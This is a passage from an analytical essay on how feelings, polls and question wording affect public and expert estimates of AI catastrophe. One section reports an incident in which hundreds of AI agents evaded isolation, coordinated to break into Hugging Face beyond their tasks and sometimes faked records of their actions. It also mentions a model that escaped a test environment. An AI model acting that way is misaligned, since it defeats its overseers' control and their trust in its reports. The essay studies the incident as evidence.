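Iris Schneider and colleagues (2021) found that people who tend to have mixed feelings in general were less prone to correspondence bias, the habit of explaining what others do by their character and overlooking their circumstances. These people were also less prone to self-serving bias, or taking credit for success and blaming failure on circumstances. In PsyPost's *New psychology research indicates that ambivalent people make less biased judgments* (2021), Schneider reasons that a stable trait probably influences judgment rather than the other way around,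 but calls for experiments. Another trait, such as a habit of careful thought, might produce both the mixed feelings and the better judgment.

It may also matter whether people connect their mixed feelings with the problem they face. The British Psychological Society's *What does an ambivalent mood do to your problem-solving skills?* describes experiments by Guarana and Hernandez in which some people were led to connect such feelings with a problem about a drug trial. These people then completed more word fragments with words related to the problem, a sign that it was on their minds. The more of these words they produced, the more likely they were to solve the problem. This held only for people with low self-control, who may otherwise have avoided a difficult problem.

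None of these studies asked about the probability of a catastrophe, and the benefits may not carry over. Questions about ordinary quantities have known answers, and people usually have some relevant experience, which they may recall if mixed feelings make them search their memories more thoroughly. They have no comparable experience of human extinction, so thinking about it longer may only give them more arguments.

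Awe and fear also differ from happiness and sadness. Fear tends to make people pessimistic about the future, whatever else they feel, and awe may make uncertainty harder to bear. If fear adds ten points of error to a person's P(doom) and openness to other views removes three, the estimate is still less accurate overall. Only an experiment that evokes both awe and fear could establish which effect is larger.

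### What being torn costs

In an interview with Lehigh Business (2023), Rothman suggests that ambivalence has a bad reputation in Western cultures partly because they value speed and positivity. But ambivalence also has drawbacks, since people with mixed feelings take longer to reach a judgment and some may put off giving a P(doom) indefinitely. If they skip the question in a survey, the published average will reflect only the people who have made up their minds.

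Others may say 50% to mean "I can see both sides". If their evidence supports 5%, that answer is 45 percentage points too high. In a group whose evidence mostly supports low probabilities, such answers will raise the average even though the people who give them don't expect a catastrophe.

People may also create mixed feelings to protect themselves. Zimmerman (2016) reports that people sometimes create ambivalence when they badly want something, and Schneider and Schwarz note that this can soften the disappointment of not getting it. Someone who hopes AI will cure a sick relative might dwell on its dangers for this reason. In that case, their mixed feelings wouldn't show that they had weighed the evidence on both sides.

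### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR sent two staff members to OpenAI, along with a researcher from Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

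The incident frightened many people. *Why I've changed my view on AI in the last 3 months* (Flourish, 2026) describes how the first news shook the writer, who spent that evening curled up, before learning the worst details. The incident is a useful test case because it was both frightening and informative.

Bayes' rule gives the change that the evidence alone supports. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9:

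new odds = old odds × P(incident | catastrophe) / P(incident | no catastrophe).

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. It is the probability of such an incident if AI will eventually cause a catastrophe, divided by the probability if it won't. The table shows how three invented ratios would change three starting estimates.

| P(doom) before | Ratio of 1.2 | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
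| 1% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 11.8% | 18.2% | 35.7% |
| 50% | 54.5% | 66.7% | 83.3% |

Several of METR's findings support a ratio above 1. The agents joined the attack even though they recognized it was outside their assigned tasks, and some risked failing those tasks to help the group. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained faked records of an agent's actions. If agents can cooperate on this scale and falsify their records, they will be harder for companies to control, and failure of control is central to most arguments for catastrophe.

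Other findings keep the ratio down. The agents were mainly trying to learn how an automated scorer worked, and METR found no sign that they falsified records to deceive people. The test's designers had unintentionally given many of them tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. The faked records that METR found were small tests. An incident like this might well happen in a world where companies later learn to control their agents, and it might even make that world more likely by prompting them to act. In *My p(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*, a forecaster describes the response to recent incidents. The forecaster is more hopeful than a year earlier that developers could stop a rogue superintelligence in time, but still thinks they probably couldn't.

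METR didn't investigate whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances. That would matter a great deal for the ratio, so reasonable people can disagree about its size.

The ratio also depends on what a person already knew. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. According to *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026), Anthropic had reported in April that one of its models escaped a test environment and posted on public web pages without instruction. Someone who had accounted for those reports should have changed their estimate less in July than someone hearing of such behavior for the first time.

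Ajeya Cotra knew the field well, but in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* she lists five things she had wrong before she joined the investigation, including the number of agents and their motive. Her surprise reflected failed predictions, which are a good reason to revise an estimate. She also writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That figure describes how close a takeover seems, in something like the modal sense of risk, and should not be read as a P(doom) above 50%.

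The evidence supports some change in judgment, but vivid details may have made the change larger. The agents gave themselves names, and one reacted with "OH MY GOD!" when it discovered the others. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* suggests that the July incidents got more attention than earlier ones partly because they made a good story and AI companies stressed their importance. Neither the agents' excitement nor a good story makes a catastrophe much more likely.

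Vividness can also correct an earlier mistake. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, someone who works for an AI safety organization says they had based their P(doom) of 5 to 15% on "emotional vibes". The writer had wanted an emotionally tolerable position, and says the vividness of the incident removed a "protective emotional buffer". If the wish for comfort had kept the old estimate too low, fear may have brought it closer to what the evidence already supported. But the writer also describes the buffer as a sense that nothing like this had ever happened, which was a legitimate reason for doubt. The post gives no new P(doom), so the size of any change is unknown.

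People risk counting the same event twice. Suppose someone starts at 10% and gives the incident a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises their estimate to 18%. They then reread the agents' messages, feel afraid, and double the odds again because 18% seems too low. Their estimate rises to 31%, but no new information supports the last 13 points.

Researchers could measure this effect by giving two randomly chosen groups the same facts about the break-in. One group would read a dry list, and the other would also see the agents' messages. The list would have to describe everything important in the messages, such as the pressure some agents put on others to sacrifice their own tasks. A higher average P(doom) in the second group would then be due to vividness.

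The researchers could also ask both groups about events that will soon be settled. A suitable question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will the Hugging Face incident swarm be confirmed to have taken OpenAI* (2026), is about whether the swarm took OpenAI's weights, the files that make up a trained model. Fourteen forecasters put the chance of confirmation before 2027 at 7%. If people who had read the messages gave higher probabilities on many questions like this one, their Brier scores would show whether the added fear had made them more accurate.

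## What the public feels and believes about AI risk

In June 2026, a few weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, Pew Research Center asked Americans how they felt about AI. According to Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 52% were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, 37% felt both equally, and 9% were more excited than concerned. The table gives the percentages for all six rounds of the survey, from Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026).

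| Date | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Concern about AI jumped in the months after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and has barely changed since, although AI has become far more capable. The flat total hides changes within age groups. Since 2023, the share who are more concerned than excited has risen from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fallen from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. The total may also hide changes in how strongly people feel. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is much more concerned now would give the same answer both times.

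*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five American surveys with randomly selected participants and found more negative than positive views of AI in all of them. The share of positive answers varied with the wording. Only 9% gave the positive answer in the Pew and Gallup surveys, which offered a middle option. When Quinnipiac University asked in March whether AI would do more good or more harm, 34% chose good and 55% chose harm. Some people who choose a middle option may therefore lean toward optimism, though the Quinnipiac question was about AI's effects rather than people's feelings.

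### Concern is not a probability

Pew didn't mention catastrophe in its question, and many people who are concerned about AI are worried about something else. In the same survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over the next 20 years.

In September, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked about catastrophe more directly. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned), though people worried much more about humans using AI to harm others. Roser concludes that most Americans believe there is a risk to humanity's survival. That may be true, but we can infer little from it about how large they think the risk is.

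Support for slowing AI down is also a poor guide to P(doom). In October, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), but they could have been thinking of jobs, schools or extinction.

The excitement and concern that Pew measures also differ from the awe and dread in the argument about distorted estimates. People can be excited about a faster phone without feeling awe, and concerned about their electricity bill without feeling dread. So even a reliable count of people who are both excited and concerned wouldn't show that AI evokes awe and dread in the same people.

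### What "equally concerned and excited" can mean

The 37% who told Pew that they felt equally concerned and excited may include both people with strong mixed feelings and people who hardly care. Pew offered no "neither" option, and only 1% of participants gave no answer, so people with no feelings about AI had to choose one of the three answers. "Equally" fits them best. Two separate ratings, as on the grid that Chaudhury and colleagues used, would have distinguished the two groups.

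Comparing polls gives a rough minimum for how many in this group weren't indifferent. Even if everyone who gave Pew a different answer or no answer was concerned about human survival when Quinnipiac asked, they would make up only 62 of Quinnipiac's 73 percentage points. The other 11 points would have to come from the 37% who were equally concerned and excited, so at least three in ten of them were worried about survival. This assumes that opinion didn't change between June and September, though news of the Hugging Face attack may well have changed it. The comparison also doesn't show how excited these people were.

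Asking people how serious they think AI's risks are can reveal differences that are missed by asking whether they feel more concerned than excited. According to Roser, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans told Pew that they were more concerned than excited, a gap of seven points. In September, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, a gap of 24 points, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The polls' timing and recruitment methods may explain part of the difference between the two gaps.

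People with mixed feelings may also be hopeful about one effect of AI and worried about another. Americans are optimistic about AI's scientific advances but worried about their jobs, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Someone can hope for new medicines and fear unemployment without either feeling affecting their estimate of the chance of human extinction.

Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, avoided this problem by collecting hopes and fears separately. They asked 330 Americans for their views on an interactive website and compared the answers with the views of 100 people Time magazine had named as influential in AI. Members of the public feared losing control of AI and saw few benefits, while the influential people saw many benefits and talked about regulation. The comparison is uneven because the researchers sorted passages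 from Time's 2023 interviews with the influential people instead of questioning them directly. Those interviews focused on each person's achievements, so their fears may not have come up.

### Awe and fear among people who know less about AI

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, a marketing paper by Tully, Longoni and Appel, measured awe and fear of AI in the same people. In the fifth of its seven studies, 1,000 online participants took a 17-question test of their knowledge of AI. They then rated their awe at the AI behind products and services, using statements such as "I have goosebumps and gasp", and their fear that AI would, for example, turn against humans or make them obsolete.

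People who knew less about AI reported more awe and more fear. On seven-point scales, each additional correct answer was associated with 0.14 points less awe and 0.09 points less fear. On average, someone with 10 correct answers therefore reported 0.7 points more awe and 0.45 points more fear than someone with 15. But the person with 10 rated AI as about 0.35 points less capable at tasks such as composing a song or piloting a plane.

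The people most in awe of AI thought it could do less. Tully and colleagues explain that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. Someone who thinks a joke requires a sense of humor will be amazed when a machine tells one, while someone who knows about pattern matching may be less impressed. This fits Keltner and Haidt's definition, in which awe depends on a failure to understand. The finding also makes it less plausible that awe leads to a high P(doom) by making people overestimate AI's abilities. If it did, the people who felt most awe should have rated AI most capable, but greater knowledge reduced awe and raised capability ratings.

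These results don't show that the same people felt both awe and fear. Teenagers are more likely than other people to play football and more likely to play the drums, but the footballers and the drummers may be different teenagers. The test results put almost no limit on how closely awe and fear go together. If knowledge has a correlation of a with awe and f with fear, the correlation between awe and fear can be anything in the range

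a · f ± √((1 − a²)(1 − f²)).

The reported statistics imply that knowledge of AI has a correlation of about −0.21 with awe and about −0.11 with fear. The correlation between awe and fear could therefore be anywhere from −0.95, where people who felt more awe almost always felt less fear, to over 0.99, where they almost always felt more. If knowledge were the only link between the two feelings, the correlation would be 0.02. Tully and colleagues measured both feelings, so they could calculate the correlation from their data, but their account of the study doesn't report it.

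Tully and colleagues also didn't ask for probabilities. They measured willingness to adopt AI with four statements, including one that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. People who knew less about AI were slightly more willing to adopt it, despite fearing it more. Tully and colleagues attribute this to awe, and the link between low knowledge and willingness grew stronger once they controlled for fear and judgments of AI's capability. That would fit a two-channel model, in which awe and fear have separate effects. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to feel awe, and people who already like AI products may be more likely to call them awe-inspiring.

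People who know more about AI are sometimes more worried about it. Brauner and colleagues cite a survey by Lee and colleagues (2024) in which people who were better educated and knew more about ChatGPT tended to see AI as riskier.

### How likely, how risky and how good?

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the best evidence on how people's views of AI fit together. It reports a survey of 1,100 people who roughly matched the German population. Each participant judged 15 scenarios picked at random from a list of 71. The scenarios were short statements about what AI would do within ten years, such as "AI will improve our health". Participants used six-point scales to rate whether they expected each scenario to happen, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and how negative or positive it was overall.

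Brauner and colleagues later compared the same public answers with those of 119 academic AI experts. The table shows the average ratings across all scenarios, on a scale from −100 to +100.

| Rating | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | +25 | +13 |
| Risk | +19 | +35 |
| Benefit | +15 | −5 |
| Overall value | −4 | −20 |

Experts expected more of these developments to happen, and thought them less risky and more useful. Even so, their overall view was slightly negative.

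Some people in the expert group had limited expertise in AI. Brauner and colleagues wrote to about 450 researchers, starting with their own contacts, and encouraged them to forward the invitation. Of the 119 whose answers they kept, 77 lived in Germany, half had worked on AI for five years or less, and 11 said they had only basic knowledge of it. The experts were also younger than the public sample (a median age of 36.5 versus 51) and mostly men. Among the public, older people saw more risk in AI, so age may explain part of the difference between the groups.

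The two groups disagreed most about the likelihood of some of the worst scenarios.

| In ten years, AI ... | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Risk: experts | Risk: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | +31 | +42 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | +18 | +44 | +57 |
| supervises our private life | +61 | +56 | +65 | +67 |

The likelihood scale had six steps, from "will not happen" to "will happen". Someone who thought extinction had a one in a million chance could do no better than choose the lowest step, and someone who was merely unsure might have chosen a step near the middle. Converting the ratings for extinction within ten years to a scale from 0% to 100% gives 12% for the experts and 40% for the public, but these figures shouldn't be read as the probabilities either group would give.

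Careless answers may also have made the public seem more worried about extinction than they were. Nearly everyone who carefully read the statement about AI destroying humanity should have given it the lowest ratings for usefulness and overall value. The public's average ratings were only −29 for usefulness and −43 for value, compared with the experts' −76 and −81, so some people probably didn't read it carefully. Random answers average zero. If the careful members of the public agreed with the experts, 46% of the public's answers would have to be random to explain its value rating, and 61% to explain its usefulness rating. Those shares would also have raised the public's likelihood rating from the experts' −76 to −41 or −29. The public's actual rating was −20, so carelessness could account for much of the gap but probably not all of it. The experts' figures are uncertain too, since only about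 25 of them would have seen any one scenario.

### Why the risk ratings matter for the affect heuristic

Both groups rated AI destroying humanity as less risky than AI supervising private life. Extinction is worse than surveillance, so people can't have been rating severity alone. They may have rated extinction as less risky because they thought it unlikely. Across all 71 scenarios, though, the public's risk ratings didn't mainly reflect likelihood, since the average ratings of the two had a correlation of only 0.15, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

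Applying the affect heuristic to P(doom) is a problem because the main experiments measured judged risk, while P(doom) is a judgment of likelihood. If the two are barely correlated for AI, a feeling that changes one might not change the other.

Brauner and colleagues also found that overall value depended on risk and benefit but not on likelihood. Differences in average risk and benefit accounted for 96% of the differences in average value between scenarios, although averaging over hundreds of people inflates this figure, as in the psychometric studies of dread. The correlation between value and likelihood was just 0.05. For example, people thought it likely that AI would drive cars and that criminals would misuse it, but they rated the misuse as the worst scenario on the list.

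The lack of a correlation between people's feelings about AI and how likely they think its consequences are doesn't rule out the affect heuristic. If people rely on it, those who like AI will think its good consequences more likely and its bad ones less likely, and those who dislike AI will do the reverse. These opposite effects can cancel out when researchers average over both kinds of scenario, as the invented ratings below show.

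| Judged likelihood | Person who likes AI | Person who dislikes AI |
|---|---|---|
| Good scenarios | +40 | 0 |
| Bad scenarios | −20 | +20 |
| Average, with equal numbers of each | +10 | +10 |

These two people would disagree sharply about an AI catastrophe, but their average likelihood ratings are the same. In the actual data, the correlation between people's average value and likelihood ratings was 0.04 among the public. A correlation this close to zero is consistent with feelings having no effect on judged likelihood, but also with their having opposite effects on good and bad scenarios.

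A better test would use only the answers about AI destroying humanity. About 230 members of the public should have rated that scenario. That would give a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.18 between how much they liked AI in the other scenarios and how likely they thought extinction was. Brauner and colleagues have published their raw data, so other researchers could run this test without another survey. It still wouldn't show whether disliking AI makes people think extinction is more likely or whether people dislike AI because they expect it to kill them.

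One weak pattern in the public data might be related to awe. People who thought the scenarios more likely also tended to think them riskier (a correlation of 0.21) and more beneficial (0.14). A single good or bad feeling about AI should push ratings of risk and benefit in opposite directions. A belief that AI will be powerful could raise both, and so could a habit of marking the high end of every scale. Awe might also raise both if it makes people see AI as powerful, but the study didn't ask participants to rate their awe.

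Among the experts, by contrast, those who valued AI more also expected more of the scenarios to come true (0.39). That could be wishful thinking, or it could be because people who expect little from AI, or dislike it, have less reason to go into AI research.

### Are risk and benefit opposites?

Members of the German public who saw more risk in AI generally saw less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64. Among the experts the correlation was only −0.30, and the difference is too large to be due to chance. Gabbiadini and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 in a smaller survey of beliefs about AI. The experts' weaker correlation fits the idea that people who know a subject well rely less on one overall feeling, and fits less well with Kahan's view that people rely on emotion more as they learn more.

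In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) assumed that people may see AI as both very beneficial and very risky. In January 2026 they surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, using four statements about AI's benefits and four about its risks, including loss of control and threats to humanity's existence. They then asked how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from analyzing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention.

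Jungherr and colleagues found, as they expected, that people who saw more benefit in AI were more supportive of its military use. People who saw more risk were also more supportive, after allowing for their other views. Perceived risk is therefore not simply the reverse of perceived benefit, since it would then have gone with less support. The researchers suggest that some people think dangerous technology makes military AI a strategic necessity. A person who fears what AI could do may want their own army to have it before an enemy does.

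The two studies' results may differ partly because of their methods. In the German survey, people rated the risk and usefulness of the same scenario together, and some may have let one answer guide the other. Each person also saw a different set of scenarios. Anyone whose set included several nasty ones would give high ratings for risk and low ratings for benefit, whatever they felt about AI in general. Both effects would make risk and benefit look more opposed than they are. Jungherr and colleagues asked people to agree or disagree with statements, and some people agree with almost anything, which would make perceived risk and benefit rise together. The inverse relation for AI is therefore probably real but weaker than −0.64, so many people could still see both great danger and great promise in it.

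In a representative American survey from 2023, people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to favor slowing its development or banning some systems (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*). The belief that AI is dangerous can therefore lead people to want the army to use more AI even if they want less of it in civilian life.

### Do frightening headlines change what people believe?

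Experiments that vary what people read come closer than surveys to establishing whether fear changes people's beliefs about AI. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks, but didn't make them less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which still worried them much more.

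Because Hoes and Gilardi assigned the headlines at random, the headlines must have caused the difference in concern. But the experiments can't show whether they did so by stirring feelings or by giving readers reasons. A headline about scientists warning of extinction might work through fear, since it has little room for reasoning, but it also tells readers that some scientists take extinction seriously, which is relevant information for anyone who didn't know it.

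Research on fear appeals has the same limitation. A fear appeal is a message meant to change people's behavior by showing the harm they face if they don't act, such as a picture of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined studies with more than 27,000 participants and found that fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behavior by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. They worked better when they also told people what they could do about the danger. Most of the messages were about health, and a frightening message about smoking usually contains facts about smoking, so the average mixes the effects of fear and information.

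Applying these results to AI takes some guesswork. A smoker can quit, but one person can do little to prevent an AI catastrophe. A frightening message about AI should therefore change behavior less than a similar message about smoking. It might still change people's P(doom), because they can revise an estimate even when they can't act on it. But if fear makes them avoid the subject, their estimates may not change.

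### The audience at Harvard

Kestin and Soares measured something rarely measured, how people's estimates of the likelihood of AI catastrophe change after they hear an argument that it is likely. Their audience heard Soares speak for about 13 minutes, listened to a 35-minute conversation in which Kestin raised counterarguments, and then asked questions. The median estimate among the 89 people who answered both surveys rose from 50% to 70%, which seems a large change for one evening's discussion.

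The survey's format exaggerates the rise in the median. People chose one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range in their calculations. The median, which is the 45th of the 89 answers ranked from lowest to highest, was in the 40–60% range before the talk and the 60–80% range afterwards. A shift in that answer from 59% to 61% would be enough to raise the reported median by 20 points. The average rose by only about six points. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and six moved down.

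The survey had no comparison group and can't separate feeling from argument, but two details give weak hints about what happened.

People's average confidence in their estimates rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and those who raised their estimates tended to gain the most confidence. In Lerner and Keltner's theory, fear goes with uncertainty about what will happen, so people might have become less sure of their answers if the talk had worked mainly by frightening them. But a persuasive speaker can make an audience both more afraid and more certain, so the rise in confidence is only slight evidence that the arguments, rather than fear, were the main reason people changed their estimates.

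Estimates also rose more among people who were new to the subject. The average increase was 12 points for people who had heard a little about it, 10 points for those who had heard a moderate amount, and 3 points for those who had heard a great deal. Among the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Either the arguments or fear could explain this pattern. People who already knew the arguments had less to learn from them, and a frightening idea becomes less frightening after people have lived with it for years.

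## How the wording of a question changes the estimate

Before the Harvard talk, the audience's median estimate was 50%. Kestin and Soares had adapted their question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median answer was 5%. The two groups differed in many ways, and AI improved a great deal between the surveys, but Kestin and Soares think the questions also contributed to the gap. They added the condition that companies proceed largely unimpeded, and they asked the audience to choose from ranges, whereas the researchers typed in a number.

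Adding a condition to a question can reasonably change the answer. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that companies will proceed unimpeded, and that the chance of extinction is 40% if they do and 5% if they don't. That person should answer 40% to the Harvard question, which includes the condition, and 22.5% to a question without it. But people sometimes give very different answers even when the questions ask about the same event.

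### One sample, two formats

The most striking example comes from a survey of the public that accompanied the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, experts and superforecasters in the tournament estimated the chances of various disasters. The organizers, from the Forecasting Research Institute, recruited the survey's 912 respondents online. Bridget Williams describes them as college graduates, largely from the UK and the US.

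When the organizers asked for percentages, the median answers were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both fell between the superforecasters' and experts' medians. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who helped run the tournament, recalls wondering whether they could have just asked random people on the internet instead.

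The organizers then surveyed the same people again in a different format. They showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). People then filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk.

| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds, after the examples | How many times lower |
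|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

With a world population of eight billion, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270.

The ratio between the two risks hardly changed. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in one format and 50% in the other. People seem to have had a fairly steady sense of AI's share of the danger but very little idea of how large the total danger is.

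The lower figures aren't necessarily closer to the truth. In the tournament, experts and superforecasters agreed that natural causes such as asteroids had about a 0.004% chance, or 1 in 25,000, of wiping out humanity by 2100. The public's median for all causes together, 1 in 15 million, is 600 times lower.

### Why the answers fell

One explanation is anchoring, the tendency for people's answers to stay close to a number they have just seen. The examples included some tiny probabilities. When Karger's team later repeated the exercise without the lowest examples, several people chose the lowest number that was left, so their answers evidently depended on the list. But Karger points out that they may only have meant that the risk is very low. Someone who meant that didn't have a probability of 1 in 30 million in mind, and may not have had 2% in mind either.

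The scale from 0 to 100 could have pulled answers up in the same way. People usually see percentages used for things like elections and rain, whose chances are often somewhere in the middle, and long odds used for lotteries. A percentage scale also leaves someone whose honest answer is close to 0% much more room to err upward than downward, so the errors don't cancel out. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes an "end-of-scale effect", in which estimates of events that are almost certain not to happen drift toward 50%.

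Rounding may matter even more. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 1 in 30 million would have to type 0.0000033%. They may not want to round down to 0%, because that would mean extinction is impossible. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public about whether AI could have experiences, defines 0% in its instructions as certainty that the event will never occur. The next whole number is 1%, which is 300,000 times their actual estimate. Rounding could therefore account for nearly all of the gap between the formats.

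For at least some respondents, the 2% estimate for 2100 was probably not just the smallest number that came to mind. Many people in the sample were willing to use decimals, and their median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2030, also given as a percentage, was 0.001%. They could have entered an equally small number for 2100.

Some people may also say 50% when they mean that they have no idea. Such answers can't explain a median of 2%, since at least half the sample answered 2% or less. Even if a fifth of the sample had said 50% for this reason, leaving them out would only move the median to what had been the 40th percentile. These answers can affect an average much more. The AI researchers in the 2023 survey had a median of 5% but an average of 16.2%. The average would be about the same if three quarters of them had averaged 5% and the rest had said 50% because they didn't know. A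 minority who expected disaster could also produce that average, and we would need to know their reasons to tell which it was.

Karger's explanation is that most people have a poor grasp of small probabilities. He thinks that people who give a low number often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000, because few things in ordinary life are that rare. If he is right, the examples may have taught people something. During the interview he asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, to estimate the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed below one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning is 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that stings probably kill more people and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the true figure at around 1 in 50,000.

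Anchoring alone would have drawn Rodriguez toward 1 in 300,000. She went well past that figure, in the right direction, because she reasoned from the example. But this is only one guess about one cause of death, and deaths from stings are recorded, so she could compare them with deaths from lightning. Knowing how rarely lightning kills doesn't help anyone estimate the risk from AI.

Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, describes another kind of instability, in which people usually treat very unlikely events as impossible but give them too much weight when asked to think about them. Someone who had never considered extinction might therefore have no P(doom) before being asked for one, and give one that is too high a minute later.

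### What the survey can't separate

We can't tell from the public survey which of these explanations is right. The organizers switched from percentages to odds and introduced the examples at the same time, so either change could have caused the drop. They also asked the same people twice, and some may have taken the second request as a hint that their first answers were too high.

An experiment with four groups could separate the effect of the answer format from that of the examples. Each person would answer once, in either percentages or odds, with or without a list of examples. Reversing the usual pairings would be especially useful. People giving percentages could see the chance of dying from lightning written as 0.0003%, while people giving odds could see only fairly common events, such as rolling a five (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). If the answers followed the examples,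 the switch to odds would have mattered little. If people gave tiny answers whenever they used odds, the format would be the cause.

Researchers would need questions with known answers, like the one about stings, to find out whether examples teach people or merely anchor them. Karger said in 2024 that his colleague Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment of this kind. In early data from a few hundred people, some ways of asking about small probabilities produced more accurate answers than others, but Karger didn't yet know whether the difference would hold up.

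Using words instead of numbers doesn't avoid the problem. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 44% of participants thought AI was at least somewhat likely to cause the end of the human race. When the research organization Rethink Priorities asked about extinction from AI within ten years, 66% chose "not at all likely". The ten-year limit must explain part of the difference. But Lina Khan considered 15% optimistic, and nobody knows what chance people have in mind when they call extinction "somewhat likely".

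People may also answer an easier question than the one they were asked. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. Vasco Grilo, commenting on the post by Morris, calculated that this would require the deaths of 99.99994% of the population. He suspects that many forecasters were instead estimating the chance of losing between 99% and 99.99%, which would leave between 800,000 and 80 million survivors. Losses on that scale are more likely than extinction.

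### Wording effects among AI researchers

AI researchers' answers also vary with the wording, though by far less than a factor of 600,000. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which each participant received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause named in the question | Median | Average |
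|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The answers to the question about control are too high relative to the others. Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the median estimate for the narrower event was twice as high. Different people answered each question, so no individual researcher had to contradict themselves.

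As with the Harvard audience, the medians exaggerate the difference because researchers tend to answer in round numbers. The averages differ by only about three percentage points. Naming a cause may still have made extinction easier to picture. It may also have made it more frightening, because lack of control is part of dread. In that case, the wording would have affected the estimates through feeling, but the organizers didn't measure how anyone felt.

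The hundred-year limit made little difference. The median stayed at 5% and the average was less than two points lower. Perhaps the researchers thought nearly all the danger lies in the next century, or perhaps they paid more attention to the word "extinction" than to the date.

Forecasts of when something will happen depend on wording too. A fixed-year question asks for the probability that an event will have happened by a given year, such as 2050. A fixed-probability question asks for the year by which the chance will reach a given level, such as 50%. A person's answers to the two should be consistent, but someone might give human-level AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2050 and also say that the chance will reach 50% in 2045. In earlier surveys of AI researchers, fixed-year questions generally produced later forecasts than fixed-probability questions. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*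 also used both kinds, but gave each participant only one.

The same choice of wording would also affect estimates of P(doom). The question "In what year will the chance that AI has caused a catastrophe reach 10%?" has an answer only if the chance eventually reaches 10%. A person who thinks it will never exceed 1% has to reject the question or give an absurdly distant year.

The 2023 percentages are out of date because researchers gave them before most of the progress that worries people today. Wording still causes problems in newer surveys of experts. A report on the Forecasting Research Institute's AI progress panel originally stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would best match a scenario of rapid progress. The experts had actually estimated what percentage of the panel would choose that scenario in 2030.

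The two can easily differ. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, and expects 85% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The expert's best estimate of the percentage is

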